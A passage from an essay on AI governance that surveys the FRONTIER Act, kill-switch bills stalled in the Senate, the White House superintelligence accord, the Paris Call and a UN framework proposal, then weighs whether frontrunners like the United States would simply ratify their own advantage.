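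The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in these areas. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but no matching bill text had appeared by late November. Trahan's change would make mistakes easier to correct, because states could strengthen a weak federal rule without waiting for Congress.

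Developers may accept a federal law to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Lieu has asked them whether they want the federal government to regulate AI or "50 states to do it". But he would reject a federal law that prevented states from going further. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. If Congress doesn't pass the Act by then, he will be better placed to push for it in January, when he joins the leadership of a Democratic House.

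Several AI bills have stalled in the Senate. One is John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it on September 16 (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's separate safety bill all had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

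Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also trying to write a bipartisan bill, but their talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The same day, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner intended to keep trying.

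A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent. If each of the other 99 senators had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the request would fail 63 per cent of the time. The defeat of these bills therefore doesn't show that most senators opposed them, but it does mean that the Senate never had to compare the bills.

### What companies and governments have signed

On September 29, the day Warner's bill failed, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An outside auditor should also assess the controls, and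 an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord created no new legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility that lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

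On October 4, Trump announced the task force led by Jay Clayton, which later agreed on deadlines with the companies. Trump called it the "Super Intelligence Force", and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but the accord gives nobody the power to punish one.

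The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to the same report. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

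On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. He can propose a framework but can't make any state negotiate one. His deadline falls in November 2027. By then, if open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download models as capable as the best closed ones of late 2026.

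### Which of these would be a deliberate choice?

The table applies the three tests of a deliberate choice to each procedure.

| Procedure | Compares the alternatives? | Body with a claim to authority? | Open to review? | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global convention | Yes, if delegates have rival drafts | Yes, the governments taking part | Depends on the treaties | Possibly the architecture |
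| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, if the founders compare it with other plans | Partly, since most countries have little say | Weakly, because the United States can block changes | The architecture, in favour of central control |
| Open global investment | No | Partly, the host government and shareholders | Yes, while regulators and courts can still act | Who owns and regulates developers |
| Citizens' assembly | It could | Yes, though nobody elects it | Yes, if it only advises | The pace of development |
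| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Yes, Congress | Yes, by Congress and the courts | When officials can shut down a system |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, Congress | Yes, by Congress and the courts | Disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| White House accord | No | Partly, a president and company leaders | Yes, but outsiders can't enforce it | Companies' internal controls |
| Paris Call | No | Partly, six governments and ten companies | Yes, but it has no enforcement | Testing and incident alerts |
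| Guterres's framework | Not yet settled | Yes, if UN members adopt it | Not yet settled | Management of AI risks |

Only the convention and Intelsat for AGI could directly settle who holds the most dangerous capabilities, and both are still proposals. The two agreements that companies and governments have signed deal with particular risks. A developer could comply with either one whether the world was moving towards one AI project or thousands of independent ones.

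### Would the frontrunners just ratify the default?

Those ahead in AI have the most influence over nearly all these procedures. MacAskill gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes because it already dominates AI. He acknowledges that his plan would let the country entrench that dominance, and that the small founding group is unjust to most of the world's people. Bostrom wants to improve the status quo rather than replace it. The White House accord leaves six companies to supervise themselves.

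The frontrunners also have less to lose if talks fail. Without an agreement, the United States keeps its chips and its lead, so it can reject any proposal it likes less than the default. The great powers had a similar advantage in 1945. Smaller countries objected to the Security Council veto but had to accept it to get a United Nations at all, though they did win a wider role for the General Assembly.

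Leaving the frontrunners out would not solve the problem. The Paris Call doesn't bind Google, Meta or any Chinese developer, and a citizens' assembly could not make them follow its decisions. A procedure led by the United States could also change the default considerably. Under MacAskill's plan, any four founders could stop the project from deploying a model, a power that no group of allies has over an American developer today.

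The original Intelsat shows that a leader's advantage can shrink. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes in 1964, but the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 per cent. However, AGI might give a leader the means to ignore its partners during negotiations, which communications satellites did not give the United States.

A temporary arrangement therefore needs a rule for what happens if members can't agree on its successor. If the arrangement continues by default, the United States gains by stalling. If the project has to stop training new models unless two thirds of the founders renew it, stalling would hurt the United States too. That rule would work only while the other founders could still enforce it, by switching off data centres or withholding chips.

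The United States is more likely to accept such a rule before anyone has AGI. American officials have good reason to expect their country to develop it first, but none of them knows who will be president when it does. A Republican who would trust Trump with 52 per cent of the votes might not trust a Democratic successor with them, and a Democrat has the same worry about a Republican president.
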